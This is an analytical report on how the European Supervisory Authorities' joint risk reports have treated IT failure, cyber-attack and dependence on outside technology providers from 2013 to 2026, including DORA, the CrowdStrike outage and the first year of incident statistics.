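# Technology and cyber risk in the joint risk reports of the European Supervisory Authorities

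## What the joint risk reports are and how they are made

The joint risk reports of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) assess what could go wrong in the EU's financial system. Three authorities write them jointly and publish them every spring and autumn. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and workplace pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers securities markets. Much of a typical edition concerns familiar financial dangers such as rising interest rates, falling share prices and bad loans. Editions from April 2014 to September 2026 also deal with IT failure, cyber-attack, dependence on outside technology companies and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

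The three authorities have operated since January 2011, according to an EU act on EU Monitor. Each works on common rules for its own sector and coordinates the national supervisors, who deal with most firms day to day. The same reform created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which has a "macro-prudential" task. This means it monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, while an ordinary supervisor checks whether a particular bank or insurer is sound. Banks, insurers and investment funds lend to one another and often buy from the same suppliers, so some risks cross sectors. The three authorities have a Joint Committee for these risks.

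The Joint Committee's core members are the chairpersons of the three authorities, under the EBA's founding regulation (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2025). The ESRB and the European Commission attend as observers. The chair rotates every year, and whoever holds it is also second vice-chair of the ESRB. EIOPA held the chair in 2025 (Huertas, 2026, *Joint Committee Of The ESAs’ Annual Report 2025*). Joint positions require consensus, which probably favours wording broad enough for a banking, a pensions and a markets supervisor all to sign.

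The legal basis for joint risk analysis is Article 54 of the founding regulations, which lists the subjects on which the authorities must cooperate. Since 2010 the list has included "micro-prudential analyses of cross-sectoral developments, risks and vulnerabilities for financial stability". The original text of Article 32 also requires each authority to assess the risks in its area at least once a year, classify the main ones, recommend remedies where necessary, and cover cross-sector risks through the Joint Committee.

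EU legislators added cybersecurity to the 2010 list, and removed measures against money laundering, with an amending regulation of 18 December 2019, as the notes to *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010) show. The matching article for EIOPA, in Better Regulation's *Article 54 Establishment*, includes the same addition. The ESAs had therefore been writing jointly about IT and cyber risk, under the general heading of risks to stability, for more than five years before the law listed cybersecurity.

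### How a technology failure becomes a financial one

If a bank's computers stop for an afternoon, the bank has an operational problem. The outage becomes a problem for the financial system when it affects firms whose own computers still work.

Suppose a country has eleven banks, and on an ordinary day each pays €100 million to each of the other ten. Every bank sends and receives €1 billion, so it needs little cash in hand and keeps €250 million spare. One morning the payment software at one bank fails, and that bank can receive money but cannot send any. Each of the other ten ends up €100 million short and covers the gap from its spare cash.

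Suppose instead that four of the eleven banks rent their payment software from the same supplier, and that the supplier fails. Each of the seven healthy banks still sends €1 billion but receives only €600 million, which leaves it €400 million short. Its buffer covers €250 million, so it must find another €150 million before the evening. Together the seven need €1.05 billion. Nobody has lost any money, because the four affected banks still hold the missing €2.8 billion, but they cannot pass it on. With these buffers, the system can withstand the failure of two banks but not three. The danger that arises when many firms depend on the same few providers is called *concentration risk*.

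The outcome depends on how the seven react. They can borrow from the central bank against collateral, and if they have enough collateral and the outage lasts only hours, the problem probably ends there. They can sell bonds quickly, which lowers the price for other holders. Or they can delay their own payments, which passes the shortage on to the banks they owe.

Meanwhile, customers of the four affected banks cannot pay wages or rent. If each bank holds €40 billion in deposits and customers withdraw 2% once the systems are back, each loses €800 million of funding, although all four were solvent throughout. Customers of the other seven banks cannot tell whether their own bank uses the same supplier, and some may withdraw their money before they find out.

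The ESAs' *Joint Committee Update on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (2026) lists settlement fails and margin breaches as examples of what high cyber risk and reliance on a few providers could cause in securities markets. A settlement fail occurs when a buyer or seller does not deliver on the agreed day, and a margin breach occurs when a trader does not post the collateral that a position requires. According to the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers also amplify operational risk in the wider economy, for both firms and public authorities.

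### One edition from start to finish

For the spring 2026 edition, for example, the ESAs first combined material from their three sectors into a single assessment. They presented it on 19 and 20 March 2026 to the Financial Stability Table, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs warn of rising risks from geopolitics and private finance* (2026) confirms. The Table is a meeting of the EU's Economic and Financial Committee, a body of senior finance officials. The ESAs published the result on 27 March with a press release, ESMA's *ESAs spring risk update highlights geopolitical pressures and rising private finance risks* (2026).

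The public version was seventeen slides, mostly about geopolitics and private finance. In it, the Joint Committee of the ESAs describes the slides as a summary of the assessment for the Table. Other editions take different forms. The Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Joint Committee deliverables* (2024), a list of a year's output, includes a spring 2024 update and an autumn 2024 report, which contains a "deep dive" into credit risk, the first of its kind. The autumn 2025 edition was again a written report. EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) uses the term "risk update" for the autumn 2026 edition. The titles don't reliably indicate an edition's form, since the 2024 list calls the autumn edition an "update" in its heading and a "report" in the reference underneath.

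A short mention in a slide deck is weak evidence that the ESAs worried less about a subject than they did in a longer report six months before, because slides have less room for a chain of reasoning. The spring 2026 slides cover the whole path from cyber risk, digitalisation and reliance on few providers to disrupted market infrastructure in one bullet point, with no figure.

The age of the data varies too, even within one edition. The March 2026 slides show market prices from that month, after the outbreak of war with Iran, alongside bank capital ratios from the third quarter of 2025 and a survey from autumn 2025. A lag of half a year matters little for capital ratios, which change slowly, but it could matter much more for cyber risk, because one newly discovered flaw in widely used software can change the level of risk overnight.

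### What the inputs can show about technology

The notes under the charts name the sources, and four kinds recur: a questionnaire to banks, a survey of national supervisors, the returns that firms file with supervisors, and market data. We can compare these sources by asking which of the numbers in the example of the eleven banks each would have revealed.

Twice a year, the EBA sends banks a questionnaire that, among other things, has them score the relevance of various factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high). On the spring 2026 slides, macroeconomic uncertainty has an average score of 3.48. Disruption to cross-border payments and transactions scores 3.00, the lowest of the five geoeconomic impacts on the chart. It is the impact most closely related to technology, though sanctions can cause it as well as technical failures. The EBA published the spring 2026 results on 18 June with *EU/EEA banks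 remain resilient amid rising geopolitical, market and technological risks* (2026), so the March slides most likely drew on an earlier round.

Scores like these are useful for ranking concerns and, where the question stays the same, for tracking how they change, but they measure opinion. A score of 3.00 is not a probability, a loss in euros or a number of hours offline. It can mean that every bank answered 3, or that half answered 1 and half answered 5. Technology risk is also hard to score because a bank that does not know about a flaw in its systems will give a low score in good faith. Each of the four banks in the example knows its own supplier but may not know that three competitors use it too.

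EIOPA surveys the national supervisors of insurers rather than the insurers themselves. Supervisors can compare firms, which no single insurer can do. The chart in the spring 2026 slides shows the share of answers in which supervisors named each large-scale risk driver as the main one for insurers, and geopolitics leads. Because the chart counts only first places, cyber-attack would score zero if every supervisor ranked it second.

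The most reliable figures come from supervisory returns, the standard forms in which firms report their finances. According to the Joint Committee of the ESAs, the EU's banks had core capital worth 16.3% of their risk-weighted assets in the third quarter of 2025, an all-time high. EBA's *EU/EEA banks display strength amid a challenging risk environment* (2026) explains that the EBA's quarterly dashboard uses the same kind of data. In the example, returns would come closest to revealing the €250 million of spare cash. They show whether a bank could cover the losses from an outage, but not whether it could get its systems running again.

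ESMA contributes share and bond prices, measures of volatility and figures on investment funds. These are the most up-to-date inputs, but in the example they would show the hurried bond sales and the fall in bank shares only after the supplier had failed. Calm prices beforehand would be little evidence of safety, because investors cannot see a shared supplier either. The ESAs seem to accept that calm markets can hide risk, and on the March slides they treat the low volatility of late 2025 as a possible sign of complacency.

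Analysts also apply judgement to the data. The dashboard in ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) uses the Joint Committee's risk categories, including operational risk, and four colours from green (potential risk) to red (very high risk). ESMA assesses what drives these risks through what it calls a "narrative-based approach". A change of colour for operational risk is therefore best read as a change in the analysts' view, not as a sign that outages have crossed a numerical threshold.

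The outcome in the example depended on four of the eleven banks relying on one supplier, but none of the four inputs contains that number. To get it, supervisors need a register of which firms buy which services from which suppliers. Financial firms have had to keep such registers since January 2025 under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also requires them to report serious incidents. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) takes its headline figure from the regulators' first annual report under that law. The figure confirms that some failures come through suppliers, but it doesn't show how many of them hurt anyone beyond the firm first hit.

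### What force the recommendations have

Each joint risk report contains advice, usually worded with "should". According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint Committee reports on risks and vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2025), the Joint Committee addressed its autumn 2025 advice to the ESAs themselves, national supervisors, financial institutions and market participants. Some of the spring 2026 advice was also for investors. In spring 2026, for example, the Joint Committee advised that firms' planning scenarios should include possible failures of telecommunications or energy supply. It set no deadline or minimum length of outage, and did not require firms to report back. A bank that ignores this advice breaks no rule unless a binding law requires the same thing.

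The advice may still carry some weight because it is addressed partly to national supervisors, who have powers over firms. A bank can read what its supervisor "should" examine and reasonably expect questions about it.

EU financial law also uses the word "recommendation" for stronger instruments. When an ESA issues formal guidelines or recommendations under Article 16 of its founding regulation, national supervisors must try to follow them. The ESRB can also issue recommendations and warnings, as it did with a warning in June 2026. Article 36 of the 2010 text, on the ESRB website, sets out the required response. An ESA that receives a warning or recommendation must convene its Board of Supervisors without delay, assess what the document means for its work and decide whether to act. If it does not act on a recommendation, it must explain why to the ESRB and to the Council, which represents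 the member states' governments. National supervisors who do not intend to follow an ESRB recommendation must discuss their reasons with the Board. Article 32, the basis for the ESAs' own risk assessments, does not trigger a comparable procedure.

The ESRB had recommended a common European framework for coordinating the response to a systemic cyber incident, meaning one that threatens financial stability and not only the firm first hit. In July 2024 the ESAs announced that they were setting up the framework, and their Joint Committee cites the recommendation as the reason. The framework's further development still depended on available resources and on measures by the Commission.

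Only binding rules such as DORA impose direct obligations on firms, and the ESAs cannot make such rules alone. They draft the detailed technical standards, which the Commission can accept or reject. In September 2024 the Commission rejected their draft standard for the registers of technology contracts.

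## IT failures and cyber-attacks in the reports of 2014 to 2023

The ESAs began advising firms on cyber risk more than eleven years before DORA applied. The first joint risk report, of April 2013, seems to have left the subject out. Its press release, the Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Joint Committee of the European Supervisory Authorities calls for action* (2013), lists six risks, from a weak economy to distrust of financial benchmarks, and none concerns technology. The second edition, the Joint Committee's *Joint Committee Report on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (2013), is dated August and has six sections on the risks listed in April and a seventh on cyber-attacks. The ESAs did not yet count cyber-attacks among the main dangers, and the four key risks listed in the second edition's press release, EBA's *European Supervisory Authorities highlight cross-sectoral risks*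 (2013), do not include them.

Two events in 2013 had drawn attention to the subject. In April, attackers flooded the systems of several Dutch and other banks with traffic in distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks. The attacks took down some banks' internet and mobile services for a time and disrupted payments by other banks. In June, US authorities charged several people over a worldwide theft in which thieves fraudulently loaded money onto prepaid cards and withdrew it from cash machines.

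The August 2013 edition describes an IT failure in mid-2012 that left a British institution unable to update balances, process payments or take part in clearing. The failure also affected its subsidiary in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Ireland's central bank then surveyed 19 banks. All had policies for keeping the business running in an emergency, and all but one routinely analysed how a disruption would affect them. But some belonged to international groups that managed IT and emergency planning centrally, and the central bank saw a risk that local boards would be too easily reassured by the group's plans.

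The Joint Committee of the ESAs also explained why operational risk differs from the risks that banks usually manage. A bank accepts the risk of lending to a weaker borrower in return for more interest. It earns nothing extra by running a fragile computer system, though it may save money by not repairing it. Banks must hold capital against operational losses, but capital doesn't restore a destroyed data centre, and an internet bank that stays offline can lose its customers while still solvent.

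### The report of March 2014

The third edition, the Joint Committee of the ESAs' *Joint Committee Report on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (2014), is dated March in its title and 2 April on its cover. By then, IT-related operational risk was one of six vulnerabilities named in the press release, EBA's *European Supervisory Authorities highlight cross-sectoral risks* (2014).

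The section also had a wider scope than in August 2013, when its title had named only cyber-attacks, although the text also discussed the British IT failure. The ESAs now explicitly counted accidental IT failures alongside malicious attacks, and they still included dependence on the internet among the risks, as they had in August. They began with complexity, arguing that as systems grow, hold more data and become more specialised, firms may lose the ability to control them safely, which can endanger a bank even without an attack.

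The Joint Committee offered little evidence. It wrote that firms had reportedly suffered cyber incidents more often in 2013 and that banks had seen more DDoS attacks, but it gave no count of either. The section's only percentage comes from a survey by the World Federation of Exchanges and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, in which 53% of the exchanges had faced some kind of cyber incident in 2012. The survey covered stock exchanges around the world, not EU banks or insurers, and counted minor and serious incidents alike. The figure shows that incidents were common, but not that they were costly or that they spread.

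A separate section on trading venues describes better-documented cases, all from August 2013 and outside the EU. A trading error at the broker Everbright caused a sharp rise on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. On 22 August a 17-minute malfunction caused a large US institution to accumulate more than 800,000 options contracts, most of which the parties then had to void. Later that day trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares stopped for three hours. The Joint Committee of the ESAs noted that light summer trading had reduced the impact. None of these incidents was a cyber-attack, which supports the decision to treat failures and attacks together.

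The ESAs worried about IT budgets partly because mergers were leaving banks with old systems that had to work with one another and sometimes couldn't cope with the volume of use. They were also concerned that some firms were not maintaining their existing systems properly, that new threats could appear after a firm had set its budget, and that the rush to launch products, especially in mobile banking, was leaving less time for testing.

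A bank might also spend too little because other banks share the benefit. An ECB paper summarised by the consultancy iason starts from the idea that cyber security is partly a public good, because each bank's defences also protect the banks it deals with, and the bank paying for them does not take that benefit fully into account. In the example of the eleven banks, a bank whose payment software failed because it had skimped on maintenance would have kept the savings, while the other ten had to find the missing cash. Low profits make the temptation stronger, but on this argument even a very profitable bank would underinvest.

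Most of the ESAs' advice in March 2014 was about management. They advised firms to strengthen their IT controls, security and governance, and supervisors to carry out deeper IT inspections with staff who had the technical knowledge. They wanted firms to test their business continuity plans, which set out how to keep working during a disruption. They also suggested joint exercises in which the industry and public authorities would rehearse a large attack, and better cross-border sharing of information about incidents. The ESAs said firms should "consider" holding capital against cyber and IT risks, but never as a substitute for managing them.

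The edition defines cyber resilience as the ability both to keep attackers out and to continue critical operations after a breach, within an acceptable time and to an acceptable level. The ESAs did not say what is acceptable, so a bank that planned to restore payments in two hours and one that planned to take two days could both be following the advice.

The ESAs cover cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and storage from a provider, and concentration risk from hardware and software vendors in a single sentence. They had therefore named the danger of shared suppliers by 2014, but they did not explain how it would spread or ask anyone to measure it.

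### Awareness and its limits

The next edition of the *Joint Committee Report on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (2014), dated August and published on 22 September, is blunter. It says that IT risks did not yet appear to be sufficiently understood in financial firms, or even recognised among supervisors. The criticism of supervisors is remarkable because the three authorities work through them. The Joint Committee's press release, *EU Supervisory Authorities update on risks in EU financial system* (2014), is milder, saying that further understanding and recognition "may be necessary" in some cases.

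The August edition added a request that IT audits cover every company in the chain, including outside service providers. In March, the ESAs had only remarked that outsourcing deserved attention. The August edition also added a description of a working model for tests, the British scheme CBEST, which was launched publicly in June 2014. Its testers use intelligence about real attackers to imitate their methods against important financial institutions, which can reveal flaws the institutions don't know they have.

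The August edition also discusses insurance against cyber-attacks. Insurers had trouble pricing it because they had little data on past losses, and some policies did not cover the cost of lawsuits and compensation. The ESAs wanted firms to set money aside for such costs or insure against them. They also wanted supervisors to have enough expertise to understand the policies.

The diagnosis had changed by March 2015. The *Joint Committee Report on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (Joint Committee of the ESAs, 2015) found that awareness of IT risk had risen among firms and regulators, but that firms were not yet building this risk systematically into their overall risk management. The finding on awareness rests mainly on the EBA's questionnaire of December 2014. Over 80% of respondents agreed that more sophisticated threats called for more resilience, and 74% reported higher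 spending on IT security and resilience. Only 58% planned to strengthen governance and risk culture, and 42% planned to improve their business continuity plans.

These answers fit the ESAs' judgement but don't prove it. A bank may have had no plans to improve its continuity arrangements because they were already good. The 74% is a share of respondents, and an increase of any size counts, so banks could truthfully report higher spending and still spend too little.

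The March 2015 edition gives some amounts, all from the United Kingdom. Recent write-downs of inefficient IT investments there exceeded £300 million. Restructuring was expected to push technology investment at some banks from 12–15% of revenue to close to 20%. For a bank with £10 billion in revenue, that would be an increase of £500 million to £800 million a year. The ESAs feared that projects on this scale would go wrong and put further strain on the systems they were meant to replace, so they saw a danger in badly spent large budgets as well as in budget cuts. The edition also mentions the June 2012 outage at the bank RBS, which interrupted account access for more than 6.5 million UK customers. RBS is very probably the unnamed British institution in the 2013 report.

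In 2015 the ESAs gave new, more precise advice that national supervisors should require firms to set tolerance limits for their key operational risks and to analyse stress scenarios. A bank could decide, for example, that its card payments may be down for four hours at most, and then work out whether it could meet that limit if its main data centre failed on the last working day of the month. Supervisors should also check that the people who measure IT risk are independent of those who run the systems. This advice partly fills the gap in the 2014 definition, since each firm must at least write down what it considers acceptable. But each firm still chooses its own limit, and one that suits a bank may be too long for the other banks waiting for its payments.

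### Cloud computing, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The ESAs listed IT risk as one of four key risks in March 2017, according to the introduction to the autumn edition by the Joint Committee of the ESAs (2017). By then, regulators were also monitoring how financial firms used consumer data and "big data" analytics. In April 2018, EBA's *EU financial regulators warn against risks for EU financial markets* (2018) listed cyber-attacks, Brexit and a sudden fall in asset prices as three possible sources of instability. The ESAs called for action in four areas, including cyber security, and promised to monitor firms' use of cloud computing.

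The full edition, *Joint Committee Report on Risks and Vulnerabilities in the EU Financial System* (Joint Committee of the ESAs, 2018), gives the explanation that was missing in 2014. Cloud services are cheaper and easier to expand than a firm's own machines. But a firm that hands critical work to a provider may find its risks harder to manage, and if many firms choose the same few providers, a technical fault or insolvency at one of them can interrupt services for all. This is the shared-supplier failure from the example of the eleven banks. The ESAs described it six years before the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, but they did not say how many firms used which provider.

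The figures in the 2018 edition again reflect opinion. In the EBA's questionnaire, 42% of respondents named cyber risk and data security as the main drivers of rising operational risk, and 16% named IT failures. ESMA had harder evidence from the firms it supervises directly. Credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades, had to report security incidents to ESMA. It also received the results of the repositories' penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into their systems. The edition doesn't give any of those results as numbers.

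The ESAs accompanied much of their 2018 advice with their own work. The EBA had issued guidance on cloud services and was drafting guidelines on IT risk. ESMA was starting a project on cloud computing, and EIOPA was surveying supervisors and insurers about cyber insurance. In 2019 the Joint Committee of the ESAs (2019) also delivered an opinion on cyber-resilience in the financial sector that referred to the Commission's plan for financial technology.

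The pandemic and the war in Ukraine then made two older concerns more pressing. In 2013 the ESAs had warned that any firm dependent on the internet for continuous service could lose business if it went offline. This applied to far more firms in 2020, when lockdowns closed offices and kept customers at home. In 2015 the ESAs had also listed state-sponsored attackers among the sources of data theft and fraud, and Russia's invasion in February 2022 made that threat harder to dismiss. The spring 2022 report, published on 13 April, seven weeks after the invasion, highlighted a rise in IT risks (Agence Europe, 2022). The war was probably one reason for this emphasis, but the move to digital services would also have justified it.

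### Which advice came back

Five editions from 2013 to 2018 have comparable full sections on IT or cyber risk. The table shows in which of these editions each piece of advice first appears and where the ESAs repeated it in substance.

| Advice | First appears | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on capital in place of managing the risk | August 2013 | March 2014, March 2015 |
| Protect IT systems and controls from budget cuts | March 2014 | August 2014, March 2015 |
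| Strengthen IT controls and audits | March 2014 | August 2014, March 2015 |
| Cooperate more across borders on IT risk | March 2014 | August 2014, March 2015 |
| Rehearse a large attack across the market | March 2014 | – |
| Extend checks to outside IT providers | August 2014 | April 2018 |
| Set tolerance limits and analyse stress scenarios | March 2015 | – |
| Monitor the use of cloud services | April 2018 | – |

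The budget advice hardly changed between the March and August 2014 editions. In March, IT systems had to be "safeguarded against adverse budgetary implications"; in August the threat was "budgetary pressures", and the rest of the sentence was nearly the same. The repetition is weak evidence that firms had ignored the advice, because about five months is too little time for a bank to replace an old payment system, and the drafters may simply have started from the previous text. The advice that appears only once is more specific, and a supervisor could more easily check whether a firm had followed it.

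### The ECB's findings of 2026

More than twelve years after the report of March 2014, IT weaknesses were still widespread. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. In this review, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, the ECB assesses the large banks it supervises directly every year, scores their risks and sets their capital requirements. On 19 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that those requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027 and that its priorities would focus on financial and operational resilience. It published *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) the same day.

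The 92% is a share of banks, so a bank with one weakness counts as much as a bank with twenty. The poor scores are therefore a better guide to severity. Neither figure measures how long services were down or whether problems at one bank would spread to others. Both figures cover only banks in countries that take part in the ECB's supervision, whereas the ESAs had been advising banks, insurers and securities firms across the whole EU.

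Concluding from the 92% that the joint reports had no effect would require knowing the share before they began and what it would be today if they had not been published. The ECB has no comparable review from before the first editions because it took over direct supervision of euro-area banks only in November 2014. There is also no control group, because the ESAs addressed their advice to all firms at once.

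The share can rise while banks improve. Suppose that every bank has five weaknesses and that an inspector has a 20% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Years later each bank has only three weaknesses, but inspections are more thorough and the chance of finding each one is 60%. The inspector now finds at least one at 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of banks. The number of weaknesses has fallen by 40%, but the published figure looks much worse. The ESAs asked for more thorough IT inspections in 2014.

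Inspections and standards did change. The EBA examined in 2022 how national supervisors assess banks' IT risk, and in February 2026 it published a follow-up on their progress since DORA began to apply, as A&O Shearman's *EBA follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under SREP* (2026) explains. A system that passed in 2014 might fail under the newer rules even if it is no weaker. Attackers have also improved, so a bank can fall behind even while strengthening its defences.

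The 92% figure counts against the idea that advice was enough. The ESAs asked firms in March 2014 to test their business continuity plans, but in its 2025 review the ECB (2025) was still imposing measures on banks for deficiencies in IT business continuity.

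## Reliance on outside technology providers in the 2024 and 2025 reports

In 2018 the ESAs explained how a fault at one shared provider could interrupt many firms at once. In their autumn report, published on 10 September 2024, they cited a real case, advising firms and supervisors to stay alert to cyber risk "as exemplified by the global IT disruption in July", according to ESMA's *ESAs warn of risks from economic and geopolitical events* (2024).

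The disruption began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its software monitors computers for signs of attack. To do this, it runs at the deepest level of the Windows operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine instead of just one program. The update went automatically to customers in many countries, so their IT departments could not test it first. Many of the affected computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

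The outage showed how a failure can spread, but it is unclear how much damage it did to EU finance. Huertas describes delays and disruptions in banking and payments, cancelled flights, and problems in healthcare and shops, but does not discuss Europe separately. The ESAs' announcement gives no figures for the number of firms affected, the length of the disruption or its cost. Financial firms did not have to report major incidents under DORA until six months later, so there was no common count across the sector.

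The ESAs treated the outage as an example of cyber risk although it was not an attack. The cause makes no difference to a bank waiting for a payment. In the earlier example, six of the eleven banks might run the same security software on the computers that send their payments. If a bad update stops those computers, each of the other five banks sends €1 billion and receives €400 million. After using up its €250 million buffer, each still lacks €350 million. Together the five lack €1.75 billion, compared with €1.05 billion when the shared payment supplier failed. A bank that had chosen a different payment supplier from its competitors could still be among the six.

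Attacks are worse than accidents in some ways. An attacker may hide, alter records or come back, so a bank may have to check its data before it reconnects. After an accident, the supplier usually knows what it changed and wants to help. But an accident can reach more firms in one morning, because the supplier's update system delivers the fault to every customer. Accidents caused by such changes are also common. *ICT Risk* (Esposito, 2026) reports that the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, reviewed non-malicious IT incidents in 16 jurisdictions and found that poor management of changes was the most frequent root cause.

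### From outsourcing to dependence on non-EU providers

Three months before the outage, the ESAs had discussed outsourcing mainly as an opening for attackers. In the spring 2024 slides, the Joint Committee of the ESAs expected reliance on IT outsourcing to drive cyber activity that year. It wrote that attacks were becoming more frequent and aggressive, though their impact had so far been limited. It also mentioned rising cyber insurance claims and a "protection gap", meaning losses that no policy covers. As evidence, it presented an EIOPA assessment in which supervisors judged digital and cyber risks to be more likely and more serious than before. The slides had one bullet point on artificial intelligence, about its growing use to improve productivity and assist decisions.

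The spring 2025 update gave technology more prominence. The ESAs advised firms and supervisors to manage data well, assess AI products critically, check that those products complied with the EU's AI Act, and implement DORA on time (ESMA, *The ESAs call for vigilance amid rising geopolitical and cyber risks*, 2025). DORA had already applied for ten weeks, so the ESAs probably thought some firms had not finished implementing it.

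By the autumn 2025 report, the ESAs were also worried about where providers were based. They advised firms to include dependence on non-EU markets and service providers in their everyday risk assessments, according to ESMA's *European supervisors tell financial institutions to stay alert to stability risks* (2025). The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that the ESAs thought increasingly sophisticated attacks, combined with firms' heavy reliance on a few IT providers that were often based outside the EU, raised the risk of systemic incidents. The annual report does not quantify the concentration.

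Sanctions, a court order or a trade dispute may stop a non-EU provider from serving a European bank even when all the provider's systems work. A second data centre run by the same company protects the bank against a fire or a broken server, but not against this loss of access. The same concern applies to market infrastructure such as clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. A bank that lost access to a clearing house in London would have to move its contracts elsewhere while its competitors were trying to do the same. The ESAs wanted firms to ensure continued access but did not tell them to switch to European suppliers. They discussed dependence on non-EU providers again in autumn 2026.

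A&O Shearman's *ESAs joint report on EU financial system risks with policy recommendations* (2025) describes the other technology advice of autumn 2025, which was to implement DORA thoroughly and use tools such as AI to strengthen cyber defences. AI can, for example, pick out an unusual login among millions. But many firms would have to buy such tools from outside, and a tool that can shut down suspicious activity needs extensive access to their systems. CrowdStrike's product was also a defensive tool with such access. A bank that follows this advice therefore needs to consider what would happen if the tool failed.

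### What DORA requires

DORA starts with the firm's own risk management. A bank's management body is responsible for IT risk. The bank must identify the systems that support its critical functions, protect them and plan how to restore them.

A bank must report major incidents to its supervisor. The European Supervisory Authorities' (ESAs') *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) sets out the deadlines. The bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one, with the root cause, within a month of the fuller report. Supervisors pass the details to the ESAs and the ECB, which can alert authorities elsewhere.

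*Testing* is meant to find weaknesses before an incident exposes them. Firms must test the systems that support critical functions at least once a year. Selected firms also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, much like the British CBEST tests that the ESAs described in 2014.

A firm must keep the contract registers. Before it signs a contract for a critical function, it must also consider whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it already depends on the same company for other services. It also needs an exit plan.

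The last element is *EU oversight of critical providers*. Under DORA, any outside company that supplies ICT services is a third-party provider, but only those designated as critical come under EU-level oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The ESAs chose them using data from the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA's four criteria are how much a large failure of the provider would affect financial services, how important its client firms are, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

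On 18 November 2025 the ESAs published a list of 19 critical technology providers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), it includes large cloud providers, data centre operators, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP among the others. The EBA became Lead Overseer, the authority that supervises each provider, and the ESAs set up joint teams to examine them.

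Article 35 of DORA lets the Lead Overseer demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and require reports on what a provider has done. If a provider refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

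The overseer can also recommend changes, for instance to security or subcontracting, but it cannot fine a provider for rejecting them. Under Article 42, the provider has 60 days to accept or explain its refusal, and the overseer can make an inadequate answer public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of a service or end the contract. This is hard to do when banks cannot replace the provider, because cutting it off could cause the disruption that supervisors want to prevent. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a designated non-EU provider only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. This gives the overseer a company in the EU to deal with, though the technology may still be run from abroad.

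In 2025 the ESAs also began operating the European Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework, which was announced in July 2024. They started regular meetings of its Forum, agreed on a crisis protocol, created a channel for sharing information about threats, and tested whether members could reach one another and how they reacted. Their annual report does not give the test results, but it mentions legal and operational barriers that the ESAs had described to the EU institutions in a separate report.

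### The first year of incident reports

DORA also produced the first common figures on major incidents across the EU's financial sector. The ESAs counted 3,383 incidents from 2025, or 0.18 per firm, for which firms had sent a final report by 5 February 2026. Banks reported more than 60% of them and payment firms another 16%. Both groups had been reporting major incidents under an older law since 2018, so their high share partly reflects their experience with reporting.

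Failures at third parties caused about 980 of the incidents, or 29%, which Walker's headline rounds up to a third. These third parties include other financial firms and infrastructure operators as well as cloud and software companies.

The 29% is a share of reported incidents, not of original faults. If one event hits several firms, each reports its own incident. Suppose 71 banks each have a separate failure, and one supplier's failure hits 29 other banks. The statistics would show 100 incidents, 29% of them from third parties, although only one of the 72 original faults was at a supplier. The European Supervisory Authorities note that such repeated reporting is common among small banks that belong to one group and share its systems. Counting each affected firm is useful for assessing systemic risk because it gives more weight to faults that spread. But the 29% alone does not show whether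 the third-party incidents came from a few widespread failures or hundreds of small ones.

The share of incidents from third parties is somewhat uncertain because the ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents notified for 2025, roughly 600, whose final reports had not arrived in time. The share would fall to about 25% if none of these came from third parties and rise to about 40% if all of them did. Some may also turn out not to have been major.

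Two events described in detail show that the problem extends beyond outages at cloud and software companies. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in TARGET Services, the payment and settlement systems run by the euro area's central banks. The main payment system was down for about ten hours and securities settlement for about eight, and some people received their salaries and pensions late. On 28 April, a power cut hit Spain and Portugal. The data centres of major banks and insurers kept running on generators, but many customers could not reach them because telecommunications had failed, and card terminals lost power or connection. Oversight of the 19 providers would have done little to prevent either event.

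Most incidents did limited harm. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000, and fewer than 18% affected other financial firms. The ESAs suggest that quick detection and good safeguards contained the damage. That may be right, but typical incidents are a poor guide to rare, large ones. Only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions, and a systemic crisis would be most likely to start with one of that size. The cost data are even weaker evidence, because firms reported a cost of zero for almost 40% of incidents, although they were supposed to include staff time spent on them.

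A third of the incidents affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten. These figures fit the ESAs' warnings about interconnection better than the low costs do.

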